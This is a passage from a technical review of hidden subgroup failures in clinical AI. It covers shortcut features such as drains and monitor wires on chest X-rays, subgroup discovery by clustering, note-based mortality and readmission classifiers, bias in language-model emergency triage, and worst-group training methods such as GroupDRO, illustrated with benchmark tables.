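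Olesen and colleagues used a more elaborate version on NIH and CheXpert images. They found the drains again, which led them to an explanation for a performance gap between men and women. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23% of men and 15% of women had a drain. A classifier that relies on drains gives high scores to more of those men, so it ranks men less well. AUROC differed significantly by sex in the original test data, but not after the team made drains equally common in both sexes. The comparison used ten random splits of the data, so a small difference could remain. Still, a developer who saw only the gap by sex might have tried to balance men and women in the training data, which would not have addressed the classifier's reliance on drains.

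The search also turned up a shortcut that the team had not expected. For atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), the clusters seemed to differ in whether wires from a heart monitor crossed the chest. The team checked 100 images from each of four clusters:

| True label | Images with wires in the best cluster | Images with wires in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

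The classifier apparently treated the wires as a sign of atelectasis. The people who checked the images were not radiologists, but monitor wires are easy to recognise.

### Fifteen clusters in a test for enlarged hearts

The most detailed study of subgroup discovery on chest X-rays is *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026), by Alceu Bissoto of the University of Bern and colleagues. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) on CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with many more recorded details. The dataset has 223,228 X-rays, including 22,281 for testing. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier detected 47% of the enlarged hearts and correctly cleared 94% of the other patients. Its AUROC was 0.86.

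The team took image features from CLIP, a network trained on everyday pictures and their captions. Their clustering program looks for the set of groups that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ log Σ [ P(group) × P(features | group) × P(score | group)^γ ]

The outer sum runs over images and the inner sum over groups. The exponent γ sets how much weight the classifier's score gets relative to the features. The team fitted 15 clusters on validation images and assigned each test image to one of them. Each cluster contained between 223 and 4,354 test images. For comparison, the team also divided the test images in 17 ways by recorded details such as sex, age, race, weight, view and other findings.

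| Measure | Recorded groups | Discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

Sensitivity differed significantly from that of all other patients in 7 of the 15 clusters and 6 of the 17 recorded groups.

The team then compared the recorded details of each cluster with those of everyone else. How the image was taken mattered most. Front and side views almost never shared a cluster, and neither did front views taken with the beam entering through the chest and those taken with it entering through the back. A beam from the front makes the heart look larger, so cardiomegaly is harder to judge. Consistent with this, when images are grouped by their recorded view, sensitivity is 46% for beams from the front and 59% for beams from the back. Support devices such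 as tubes and pacemakers also distinguished several clusters. Sex had a mild influence in five clusters, and most racial categories had none.

| Cluster | What its images share | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | high scores | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| A10 | high scores, beam from the back, pacemakers | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
| A9 | women, high scores, support devices | 59% | 83% | 0.81 |
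| A4 | support devices | 39% | 96% | 0.87 |
| A14 | support devices | 15% | 98% | 0.82 |
| A6 | nothing identified | 22% | 96% | 0.82 |
| A0 | men, high body mass index | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |

Some clusters are unexplained. A6 has no strong link to any recorded detail, and A4 and A14 have similar profiles but sensitivities 24 points apart. The team suggests that a specialist look through such clusters for a shared property. If the specialist finds none, the hospital could refer patients in these clusters to a doctor and keep the images as a hard test for later versions of the classifier.

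### Differences that the clustering creates

The wide range of sensitivity looks alarming, but clusters formed partly from a classifier's scores will differ in their error rates even if the classifier has no hidden weakness. Take an invented classifier whose probabilities are exactly right, and group its patients by score:

| Predicted probability | Patients who are ill | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUROC |
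|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0.5 |

The classifier flags everyone in the last row and no one in the other two, so its sensitivity has to be 100% in the last row and 0% in the others. These groups only show which patients had uncertain predictions.

Bissoto and colleagues correctly argue that disease rates alone cannot explain the differences in sensitivity and AUROC. However, both measures depend on the spread of scores within a cluster. For example, patients with similar scores are hard to rank, which lowers AUROC.

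Cluster A5 seems to be an example of this. The bell curves in the earlier invented example have the same overall AUROC as the real classifier (0.86) and almost the same sensitivity (48%) when the threshold is set so that 94% of healthy patients fall below it. Among only the patients above the threshold, the AUROC would be 0.68, and if 15% of all patients have an enlarged heart, 59% of those above the threshold would have one. In A5, the AUROC is 0.67 and about 61% of patients have an enlarged heart. A5 therefore looks like an ordinary sample of the patients the classifier flagged, with no clear sign of a hidden weakness.

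A5 is also the only cluster whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients. Without A5, the clusters' AUROCs range from 0.77 to 0.89, only a little wider than the range for the recorded groups. The correction for multiple comparisons is strict and some clusters are small, so real differences may have gone undetected. But the AUROC results add little evidence that the clusters expose failures.

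The lowest sensitivity, 10% in A0, has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, which implies that the cluster has only about 35 patients with an enlarged heart. The team suggests that hospitals could flag patients with A0's characteristics for a doctor to assess, but this goes further than the evidence. In the recorded groups, sensitivity was 48% for men and 47% for patients with a body mass index above 40, so being a heavy man is evidently not why the classifier misses the patients in A0.

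The team's earlier paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, varied γ and found that the accuracy gap between clusters grew as the scores counted for more, as expected if the scores create part of the gap. For the X-rays, the team chose γ = 10, just before the clusters became much less uniform in their recorded properties.

The sanity checks are better evidence. The team added two artificial marks to the X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag in a corner. Each mark appeared on 80% of the training images with an enlarged heart and 20% of those without. In the test images, each mark was equally common with and without an enlarged heart. Without any information about the marks, the program formed separate clusters for images with no mark, only the lines, only the tag, and both. The accuracy in each cluster was close to that of the true group. Someone who knew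 about only one mark would have missed much of the accuracy gap between groups.

So the method can find a strong, visible shortcut that nobody has recorded. But the marks were conspicuous by design, so the test is weak evidence that the method can find subtle differences. It also doesn't show how often the method raises a false alarm. The team could check this by shuffling the image features between patients with similar scores and measuring the gap that remains, since the clusters could then no longer reflect real properties of the images.

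Repeating the search with different features also helps separate real groups from accidents. The team did this with BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text. A cluster like A5 appeared again with the same AUROC of 0.67, as expected if the scores produce it. More interestingly, a cluster of high scores with many pacemakers also reappeared. Pacemaker labels existed for only 200 test images, but the team reached the same suspicion with two different networks and went on to use the original cluster in retraining. Most of the other clusters changed. BiomedCLIP's were more closely tied to lung disease and age, and no longer to body mass index.

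To check whether a cluster is a real problem, a developer can compare patients with the same score inside and outside it, as described earlier for demographic groups. If 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 are ill outside A6 but 50% are ill inside it, the classifier underestimates the risk for those patients in A6. If the shares are equal, the low sensitivity in A6 only means that its patients have low scores.

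### Expected and unexpected diagnoses

Patients can also be grouped by their medical history, without using the classifier's scores. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated how likely each diagnosis was before the X-ray. They linked MIMIC-CXR images to discharge summaries from the same patients' earlier hospital stays and trained text classifiers to predict the X-ray labels from those summaries alone.

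The summaries were moderately informative. AUROC was 0.75 for edema and for pleural effusion, 0.71 for pneumothorax and 0.59 for pneumonia. Many of the most useful words make medical sense, such as "metastatic" for a lung lesion, "rib" for a fracture and "lasix", a drug that removes excess fluid, for edema.

Wang and colleagues then tested an ordinary X-ray classifier on 20,770 images. For each label, they compared the quarter of images with the lowest predicted risk, where a positive finding is unexpected, to the quarter with the highest. They also set one threshold per label for all patients, so that 95% of patients without the finding scored below it.

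| Finding | AUROC, low risk | AUROC, high risk | Sensitivity, low risk | Sensitivity, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.81 | 0.73 | 5% | 40% |
| Edema | 0.90 | 0.81 | 25% | 52% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.94 | 0.88 | 39% | 69% |
| Atelectasis | 0.83 | 0.74 | 19% | 33% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.86 | 0.84 | 27% | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.71 | 0.69 | 17% | 26% |

The classifier ranked patients better when the finding was unexpected, and the difference was significant for 7 of the 13 labels. But with a shared threshold, it missed a far larger share of unexpected findings than of expected ones. For example, it missed 19 of every 20 enlarged hearts in patients when little in their history suggested one.

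The reason is that high-risk patients get higher scores whether or not they have the finding. Among patients without an enlarged heart, the shared threshold flagged 15% of those at high risk but under 1% of those at low risk. A separate threshold for low-risk patients, set to flag 5% of those without an enlarged heart, would raise sensitivity in this group from 5% to 29%. Wang and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be most useful for catching unexpected findings, but a hospital that used one threshold for everyone would lose most of that benefit.

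High-risk patients may be harder to rank because those without the current finding often have other signs of illness. For example, someone with heart failure may have an abnormal chest X-ray even on a day without edema. A classifier may also have learned to use signs of a history of heart disease, such as a pacemaker or the traces of an operation, as a shortcut. That would help it distinguish heart patients from healthy people, but would not help it identify which heart patients currently have edema.

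The team ran two further tests in which the history no longer helped predict the label. In the first, they paired each patient who had a finding with one who did not but whose predicted risk was nearly identical. In the second, they kept everyone but reweighted the images with the earlier formula for balancing disease rates between hospitals, using history in place of hospital. This gave more weight to cases whose label was surprising given the history.

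| Finding | AUROC, all patients | Reweighted | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Edema | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Lung lesion | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

AUROC fell significantly for all 13 labels in the matched pairs, by 0.07 to 0.19. After reweighting, it fell significantly for six labels, by no more than 0.06.

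The matched result overstates how much the classifier relies on the link between history and diagnosis. Few patients have any given finding, so matching keeps nearly all of them and discards most patients without it. The patients without the finding who remain mostly have a high predicted risk, which makes them the hardest to tell apart from patients who have it. Reweighting gives a fairer estimate because it preserves the overall mix of histories and the share of patients with each label. After reweighting, the classifier retains most of its ability to rank patients.

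AUROC fell in both tests, which would not have happened if patients with the same label looked alike on an X-ray whatever their history. The falls therefore show that history is reflected in the images, or at least in the scores. Neither test can show whether the classifier uses a shortcut, relying on irrelevant traces of that history, or whether the high-risk patients are simply harder to diagnose. Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule out either explanation.

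The labels may also contribute, because a radiologist who knows that a patient has had heart failure may be more likely to call a faint haze edema. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of written reasoning by people reading chest X-rays, suggests that this effect is small on average. Readings that mentioned the patient's background were 29.4% accurate, compared with 24.9% for the others. Between readings of the same image, the difference shrank to 1.4 percentage points, and mentioning the background was associated with a worse reading almost as often as with a better one. The readers chose whether to mention the background, so this was not a controlled experiment.

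For a hospital, one advantage of grouping patients by their history rather than by discovered clusters is that doctors already know what the groups mean. Wang and colleagues also split patients by whether an earlier summary contains a term for the finding, a cruder method that needs no text classifier. For atelectasis, AUROC was 0.83 for patients without an earlier mention and 0.76 for those with one. But both methods require an earlier hospital stay, so the study left out new patients, whose diagnoses are often the least expected.

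## Classifiers that read clinical notes

Clinical notes state a patient's history directly, whereas an X-ray shows it only indirectly, for example through a pacemaker. Notes also reflect what doctors and nurses suspected, which tests they ordered and what they chose to write down. A classifier trained on notes can therefore learn from the staff's judgement as well as from the patient's condition, and staff habits differ between hospitals.

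### What the words in a note depend on

Many words in clinical notes are predictive because they reflect what staff already expect or suspect. A nurse's note that a family is coming in to discuss comfort care predicts death very well, because the doctors already expect it and may be about to withdraw treatment. A classifier that has learned the phrase "comfort care" gets the answer right but tells the staff nothing new. Similarly, an order for a blood culture means that someone suspected an infection, whatever the result.

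Clinical notes blur Yang and colleagues' distinction between core features and attributes. On an X-ray the two are fairly easy to tell apart, since the appearance of the lungs is evidence of disease and the scanner's marks are not. In a note, a doctor's suspicion is evidence of disease, but it also depends on the doctor's training and the hospital's forms. Doctors at two hospitals could write very different notes about the same patient, even if the X-rays taken at each were nearly identical.

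If staff take one group's symptoms less seriously, their notes about those patients will sound less alarming, and a classifier may underestimate the risk. A classifier that predicts death in the hospital at least has a dependable label, because the label doesn't depend on how a radiologist phrased a report. However, a dying patient who goes home or to a hospice counts as a survivor.

### Predicting death from the first 48 hours

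Besides its 16,149 training examples, MIMICNotes has 3,229 for validation and 6,460 for testing. About 9.5% of the patients died. The classifier is a small neural network with three layers, and its input is the 5,000 term scores mentioned earlier. A common formula for such a score is

score = (times the term appears in the patient's notes) × log(number of patients / number whose notes contain the term)

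With natural logarithms, a term in 1% of patients' notes has a weight of 4.6, and a term in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The scores ignore word order, so "sepsis" counts the same whether the doctor diagnosed it or ruled it out. The X-ray labelling software has a stage for making this distinction.

The table compares ordinary training with a program that predicts survival for everyone.

| Score | Ordinary training | Predicting survival for everyone |
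|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.9% | 50% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 59.7% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 18.7% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.853 | 0.5 |

Worst-group accuracy was 24.2% under another of the benchmark's rules for choosing model settings. Both figures are very poor for a classifier whose average accuracy is above 90%.

The average and balanced accuracy imply that the classifier correctly identified about 21% of the patients who died and 98% of the survivors. In the test set, it would have flagged about 130 of the roughly 610 patients who died, and wrongly flagged 80 or 90 survivors.

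The decision threshold explains nearly all of this. With bell-curve scores like those in the earlier invented examples, an AUROC of 0.853, correct probabilities and a death rate of 9.5%, a classifier would find 22% of the deaths at a threshold of 0.5, almost exactly what the real classifier found. The real classifier's probabilities were also close to correct, with an average calibration error of 2.1 percentage points. In the bell-curve example, lowering the threshold to 9.5% would find 77% of the deaths and flag 23% of the survivors. Training losses that correct for the rarity of death have a similar effect on the real data.

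Sex explains little of the low worst-group accuracy. The worst group must be either the women who died or the men who died, and if accuracy is 18.7% for one, it is roughly 23% or 24% for the other. The test set should contain about 270 women and 340 men who died, so the difference has a standard error of more than 3 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points. Balanced and group-balanced accuracy are also nearly equal, as expected if the classifier performs similarly for both sexes.

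MIMICNotes therefore mainly tests how a method handles a rare label. A method that raises worst-group accuracy from 19% to 70% on this task has probably moved the threshold, so the result is little evidence about whether it would help a neglected group of patients.

### Error rates by sex, insurance and race

Yang and colleagues took the task from an earlier study that covered more attributes. Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019), in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, predicted hospital death from the notes of 25,879 MIMIC-III patients who spent more than 48 hours in intensive care. They left out discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay and which would often reveal the outcome. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each word score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

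AUROC was 0.84, and adding age, race, sex and insurance to the notes raised it only to 0.85. The error rate was higher for women than for men, and much higher for patients with public insurance than for those with private insurance. Both differences were statistically significant.

An error rate of this kind is one minus the average accuracy within a group, so it depends on the share of the group that died. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 21% of deaths and 98.4% of survivors in every group. Its error rate is 7.8% in a group where 8% of patients die and 10.9% in a group where 12% die. The classifier is equally good in both groups, so the 3-point gap comes entirely from the difference in death rates.

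Publicly insured patients did die more often. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues also fits this explanation. They predicted readmission within 30 days from 4,214 notes from a psychiatric unit in New England, and privately insured patients had both the higher error rate and the higher readmission rate. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that notes predict outcomes better for whichever group uses a service more regularly. But the groups they name as the more regular users, the publicly insured in intensive care and the privately insured in the psychiatric unit, are the groups with more errors.

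The death rate explains less for women, because on MIMICNotes it was only about half a percentage point higher than men's, which would add roughly 0.4 points to their error rate. A gap this small might still have looked statistically significant. The team repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the same patients, and if the confidence intervals reflect only the variation between splits, they are much too narrow. Comparing each group's sensitivity and specificity would have been more informative than comparing overall error rates.

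The evidence on race is mixed. Earlier work by the same first author found that errors in predicting death differed between racial groups. In the psychiatric notes, the error rate was highest for Black patients, but the differences were not significant.

The study also found that the content of notes differs with the patient's race and sex. The team used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, to sort the vocabulary into 50 topics. A topic about kidney problems was four times as prominent in the intensive care notes of Black patients as in those of White patients, and one about lung disease was more prominent in women's notes than in men's. In the psychiatric notes, anxiety topics were more prominent for White patients, while psychosis topics were more prominent for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. Deleting every mention of race would not remove these patterns.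 Some of them probably reflect real differences in illness, but a psychosis diagnosis also depends on the judgement of the person who wrote the note.

### Writing style as a shortcut

Hospitals often send patients with a particular condition to particular members of staff, so a classifier can predict the condition from how those staff write. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the text equivalent of a hospital's marks on an X-ray. MIMIC-III alone has about 3,500 healthcare professionals, so it could contain many such signals.

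A stock phrase can change a classifier's prediction substantially. Suppose one specialist sees the sickest patients, and a classifier learns from the training data to multiply the odds of death by four when a note contains that specialist's favourite phrase. A patient whose other notes suggest a 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4, and the phrase raises them to 1 to 1, or a 50% risk. If a second hospital has the same phrase in its standard template, the classifier will raise false alarms throughout that hospital.

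One remedy is to reweight the notes by author, as described earlier for hospitals. This is difficult with thousands of authors, because many have written no notes about patients with a given condition, or only a few, which would get enormous weights.

Feder and colleagues instead estimate the notes that other authors would have written. Take patient A, whose last progress note and discharge summary both come from the same doctor. Their program finds a patient B with similar medications and laboratory results, who had the same first doctor but whose discharge summary came from someone else. A language model turns each note into a list of numbers, x, and the program computes

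estimated summary for A = x(A, progress note) + [x(B, summary) − x(B, progress note)]

The result represents the summary that B's second doctor would have written about A. Adding it to the training data with A's true label weakens the link between the label and the doctor who wrote the summary.

The bracket also contains whatever happened to B between the two notes, such as a sudden recovery. Matching patients on drugs, test results and the label itself reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The method also assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of doctor and the content of the note, which is a strong assumption in a hospital.

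The main test was finding mentions of medical conditions in patient reports. The team trained on part of MIMIC-III and used another collection, i2b2-2010, as the unseen hospital. Compared with ordinary training, the estimated notes raised precision on i2b2-2010 by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. Reweighting, GroupDRO, IRM and MMD (which matches feature distributions) also helped, but less. None of these methods helped on held-out MIMIC-III notes, where only extra notes that a language model generated without any matching gave a slight gain.

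A second task was to divide notes into sections without using the headings, because headings differ between hospitals. The estimated notes again helped most on another hospital's data.

These results look better than those on X-rays, where none of seven alternatives consistently beat ordinary training at the hospital in Alicante. A training method may be able to learn more from notes by many authors than from images from two hospitals. The tasks also transfer more easily between hospitals than predicting death or readmission does, because the notes name the condition, while death and readmission also depend on how each hospital treats its patients.

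### Four hospitals in one health system

*Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared results by hospital for a prediction of this harder kind. Its language model, ClinicLLM, has 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers first trained it to predict hidden words in 7.2 million notes written at four New York hospitals. They then trained it on 222,824 notes from the start of hospital stays to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. An earlier study with the same underlying model reported an AUROC of 0.799.

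Performance was worse at the hospitals with fewer training notes. It was also worse for older patients, those with many illnesses, and those with government or unspecified insurance. According to Rahman and colleagues, the earlier study found lower performance for Black patients, patients over 80 and the internal medicine department.

Some of these groups may be harder to rank, just as high-risk patients were harder to rank on X-rays. The model also had an unusual limitation, as it could read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average note had about 1,200 words, so the model missed more than half of a typical note and presumably even more for patients with complicated histories. The team linked note length, among other factors, to performance.

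The team then tried three ways of adapting the model:

- training it separately on each hospital's own notes
- adding similar notes from other hospitals to the training data of the two smallest
- sorting all notes into four clusters and training on each cluster

Training on each hospital's own notes worked best, raising AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%, and it helped most where data were scarce. This is probably because the largest hospital supplied 60% of the notes in the first stage of training, so a model trained on all the notes mostly learned that hospital's way of writing.

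All four hospitals supplied training data, so this was not external validation. They also belong to one health system and may share templates and record-keeping rules, so an unrelated hospital would be a harder test.

### Language models in emergency triage

Hospitals can now give a patient's record to a general-purpose language model and ask how urgent the case is, without training a classifier. To look for bias in such models, researchers often change one detail in a record and see whether the answer changes. Both versions describe the same patient, so a changed answer cannot be due to differences in age or illness between groups, which can affect comparisons of error rates.

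Most tests of this kind cannot show whether the changed answer was wrong. Philip Jarrett and colleagues could check this in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, because they used records of patients whose outcomes were known. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team took emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models chose the right patient at a rate well above chance.

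The team then added a single detail to the record of the patient who later got worse. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, according to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, which gives these results:

| Change to the record | Effect on the patient who later got worse |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Lost priority in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with some harm in every model and dataset |
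| Psychiatric emergencies | Lost priority in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatising wording in place of neutral wording | Lost priority more often, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harm |

Some of the effect attributed to stigmatizing wording may come from medical facts, because some of the paired phrases differed in both. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe patients in different medical situations. Another pair replaced several chronic conditions with 17 visits in a year.

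It is unclear whether the models were wrong to give frequent visitors lower priority. If these patients deteriorate less often than others with the same vital signs, lower priority would be right on average, though dangerous for those who do get worse. The experiment added the label to patients who had already turned out to be seriously ill, so it could measure only the harm. Comparing real frequent visitors with other patients whom the model ranks equally would show whether it gives the label too much weight.

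Another October 2026 study seems at first to contradict the result on race. This account of it comes from a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026). Researchers at Drexel University and the University of Michigan had teams of language models assess 120 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess, and varied only the patient's race. Adding the word "Black" made the teams' decisions more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and less urgent in none. The runs are far from independent because they reused the same cases and the same five models, but the direction is very consistent.

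The two findings are compatible. Jarrett and colleagues counted cases in which a seriously ill patient lost priority because of a detail, and a model that treats Black patients as more urgent would not lower their priority. It could still harm other patients by moving them down the queue. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also varied sex and race, and reported persistent biases involving combinations of the two.

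Human triage is a poor standard for judging these models. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of about a third of the most serious cases. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a priority. Using nurses' decisions as labels would therefore raise the same problem as using biased radiology reports. Jarrett and colleagues avoided this problem by using patients' later outcomes as labels.

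Hospitals could also screen notes for stigmatising wording before a model reads them. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, annotated more than 77,000 MIMIC-III notes to test whether a language model can recognise such wording. Rephrasing an insult is safe enough, but deleting a statement that the patient used heroin that day could hide something the doctor needs to know.

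### Why so few studies compare hospitals

Public X-ray collections for testing classifiers come from several hospitals and countries, but the MIMIC notes and the emergency records in MIMIC-IV-ED all come from Beth Israel Deaconess.

Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing clinical notes, because names, dates and family details can appear anywhere in a note and a hospital has to find and remove them all first. Feder and colleagues say that privacy and the scarcity of patients with rare conditions prevent researchers from simply collecting enough data to break the link between writing style and diagnosis. They had to use private data for their second cross-hospital test, and ClinicLLM's notes belong to the health system that wrote them, so outsiders cannot easily repeat either comparison.

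Work on triage software has the same weakness. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies, not all of them about notes, and found too little external validation and poor reporting of calibration. Only four studies of adults were similar enough to combine. Their pooled AUROC was 0.874, but a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between 0.80 and 0.92.

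Even with a second hospital's notes, a drop in AUROC there could come from differences in how notes are written or in what the label means. Hospitals differ in when they send dying patients to a hospice, which changes how many deaths they record. A hospital may also have no record of a readmission if the patient goes to a competitor.

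## Training and selecting models for the worst group

A new decision threshold changes how a classifier's scores are used without changing how it was trained. Many training methods directly target performance on the worst group, most by giving more weight to errors on small or poorly served groups.

### How the methods work and what data they need

Reweighting gives each training image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. On CheXpert, this makes an image from the smallest group (506 images) count 102 times as much as one from the largest (51,606), and raises the smallest group's share of the total loss from 0.3% to a twelfth. Resampling reaches the same balance by drawing images from small groups more often. With the 2023 benchmark's defaults of 108 images per step and 20,000 steps, resampling would use each image in the smallest group about 360 times and each image in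 the largest three or four times. With so many repeats, a network can memorise the small group's images, including any wrong labels, without learning what the images have in common.

Reweighting fixes the weights before training starts. GroupDRO adjusts them along the way. At each step it updates the weight q_g of every group using that group's current average loss L_g:

new q_g = q_g × exp(η L_g) / Σ q_h exp(η L_h)

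The sum over all groups h keeps the weights adding up to one. The network then takes a step that reduces Σ q_g L_g. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.1. With η = 0.01, the benchmark's default, the ratio of the two weights grows by 0.5% per step. If the losses never changed, the first group would have 62% of the weight after 100 steps and 92% after 500. In practice, the first group's loss falls as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

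GroupDRO works badly if the network memorises its training images. The loss is then near zero in every group, so the group weights no longer indicate which group of new patients the network will perform worst on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined GroupDRO with strong regularisation, which makes memorising harder.

The loss can also be a poor measure of which group a model serves worst when the outcome is more common in some groups than in others. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used Stanford hospital records to predict deaths. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave every patient their group's average risk would have losses of about 0.04 and 0.17, so GroupDRO would give the older group more weight even if the model served both equally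 well. The AUROC for patients aged 18 to 29 was 0.73, as low as for the oldest group, but so few of them died that GroupDRO would give their loss little weight. Pfohl and colleagues also tested versions of GroupDRO that subtract a baseline from each group's loss or use AUROC instead of the loss.

Another approach needs less computation because it retrains only the last layer. The developer trains the whole network as usual, then freezes the other layers and retrains the last one on balanced data. The last layer has only a few thousand of the network's millions of parameters, so a small balanced dataset may be enough. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes this dataset from validation images with recorded attributes. On CheXpert, a set with equal numbers from all twelve groups would have only about 800 images, if the validation set has the same proportions as the training set. Classifier retraining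 (CRT) reuses the training images and balances them by group or, if no attributes are available, by label.

Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, then trains a second one with more weight on the training images that the first got wrong. CVaRDRO gives extra weight throughout training to the images with the highest losses. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks together and uses the first one's biases to choose which images to weight more heavily when training the second.

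These methods all assume that the images where a network disagrees with the label come from neglected groups. On chest X-rays, many of these images may have wrong labels instead. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and a network gives the medically correct answer for 90% of images. It will disagree with the label on 14% of images, and about a third of those will be label errors. If JTT then weights these images ten times as heavily as the rest, images with wrong labels will make up 20% of the total training weight instead of 5%.

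| Method | Attribute data needed for training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, or any method that balances by label | None |
| Reweighting, resampling or GroupDRO by group | For every training image |
| DFR by group | For a smaller, balanced set |
| JTT, CVaRDRO, LfF | None |

Developers of the methods in the last row have usually chosen the settings on validation images with recorded attributes, so they still needed attribute data for some patients.

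### Results of the 2023 benchmark

Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then reran the best combination with three random seeds. The next table comes from the most favourable scenario described earlier, where the attributes are known and the settings are chosen on the test set. A hospital could not choose settings this way, so the figures are best cases.

| Training | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | CXRMultisite |
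|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.2% | 68.9% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| GroupDRO | 74.5% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 19.3% |
| Reweighting | 75.7% | 71.6% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Resampling | 75.3% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 1.1% |
| Balanced softmax | 75.4% | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.5% |
| CRT with reweighting | 76.0% | 70.8% | 58.7% | 27.8% |
| DFR | 71.7% | 68.9% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| JTT | 61.3% | 67.3% | 65.9% | 0.0% |

GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points on CheXpert and 54 on MIMICNotes. But balanced softmax, which corrects only for how rare a label is, did just as well on both tasks. GroupDRO clearly outperformed the other methods only on MIMIC-CXR, where it gained 5.5 points over ordinary training.

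In the "best case" experiment, DFR scored 6.7% on MIMICNotes, compared with 67.3% in a harder experiment without attribute data. Its average accuracy varied by about 20 points between the three seeds, so the search probably picked unstable settings that happened to do well in one run.

No method averaged above 28% worst-group accuracy on CXRMultisite, where the hospital predicts the diagnosis for 90% of patients. Tossing a coin would give about 50% in every group. The best method, CRT with reweighting, had a balanced accuracy of 66.8% and a group-balanced accuracy of 58.7%. By the same arithmetic as before, it was right for about 69% of patients whose hospital predicted the correct label and 49% of the others. Balanced softmax was right for 99.9% and 0.9%. Retraining the last layer therefore removed most of the reliance on the hospital but left a classifier with little ability to recognise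 pneumonia. The smallest group has only 574 pneumonia images, and Rafferty and Rajan's audit suggests that many of their labels are wrong.

Worst-group accuracy also depended on the network and its pretraining. Yang and colleagues tried 11 combinations of network and pretraining on everyday images. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40% to 59% with ordinary training but varied less with DFR, from 69% to 75%.

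### Which groups to train on

When Yang and colleagues withheld the attributes, GroupDRO could treat only the labels as groups, and they chose the settings by worst-class accuracy on validation data.

| Task | GroupDRO with attribute and label | GroupDRO with label only |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 74.4% | 67.4% |
| MIMICNotes | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| CXRMultisite | 19.3% | 0.0% |

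On CheXpert, the race and sex data did not help, as expected if the main problem is that "No Finding" is rare. Attributes appear to help on MIMICNotes, but GroupDRO's results there varied by 6 points between seeds, and balanced softmax reached 73.1% without attributes. On MIMIC-CXR, where the labels are fairly even but the race-by-sex categories are not, balancing by label did slightly worse than ordinary training. On CXRMultisite, balancing by label could not correct for a hospital signal that it had no information about.

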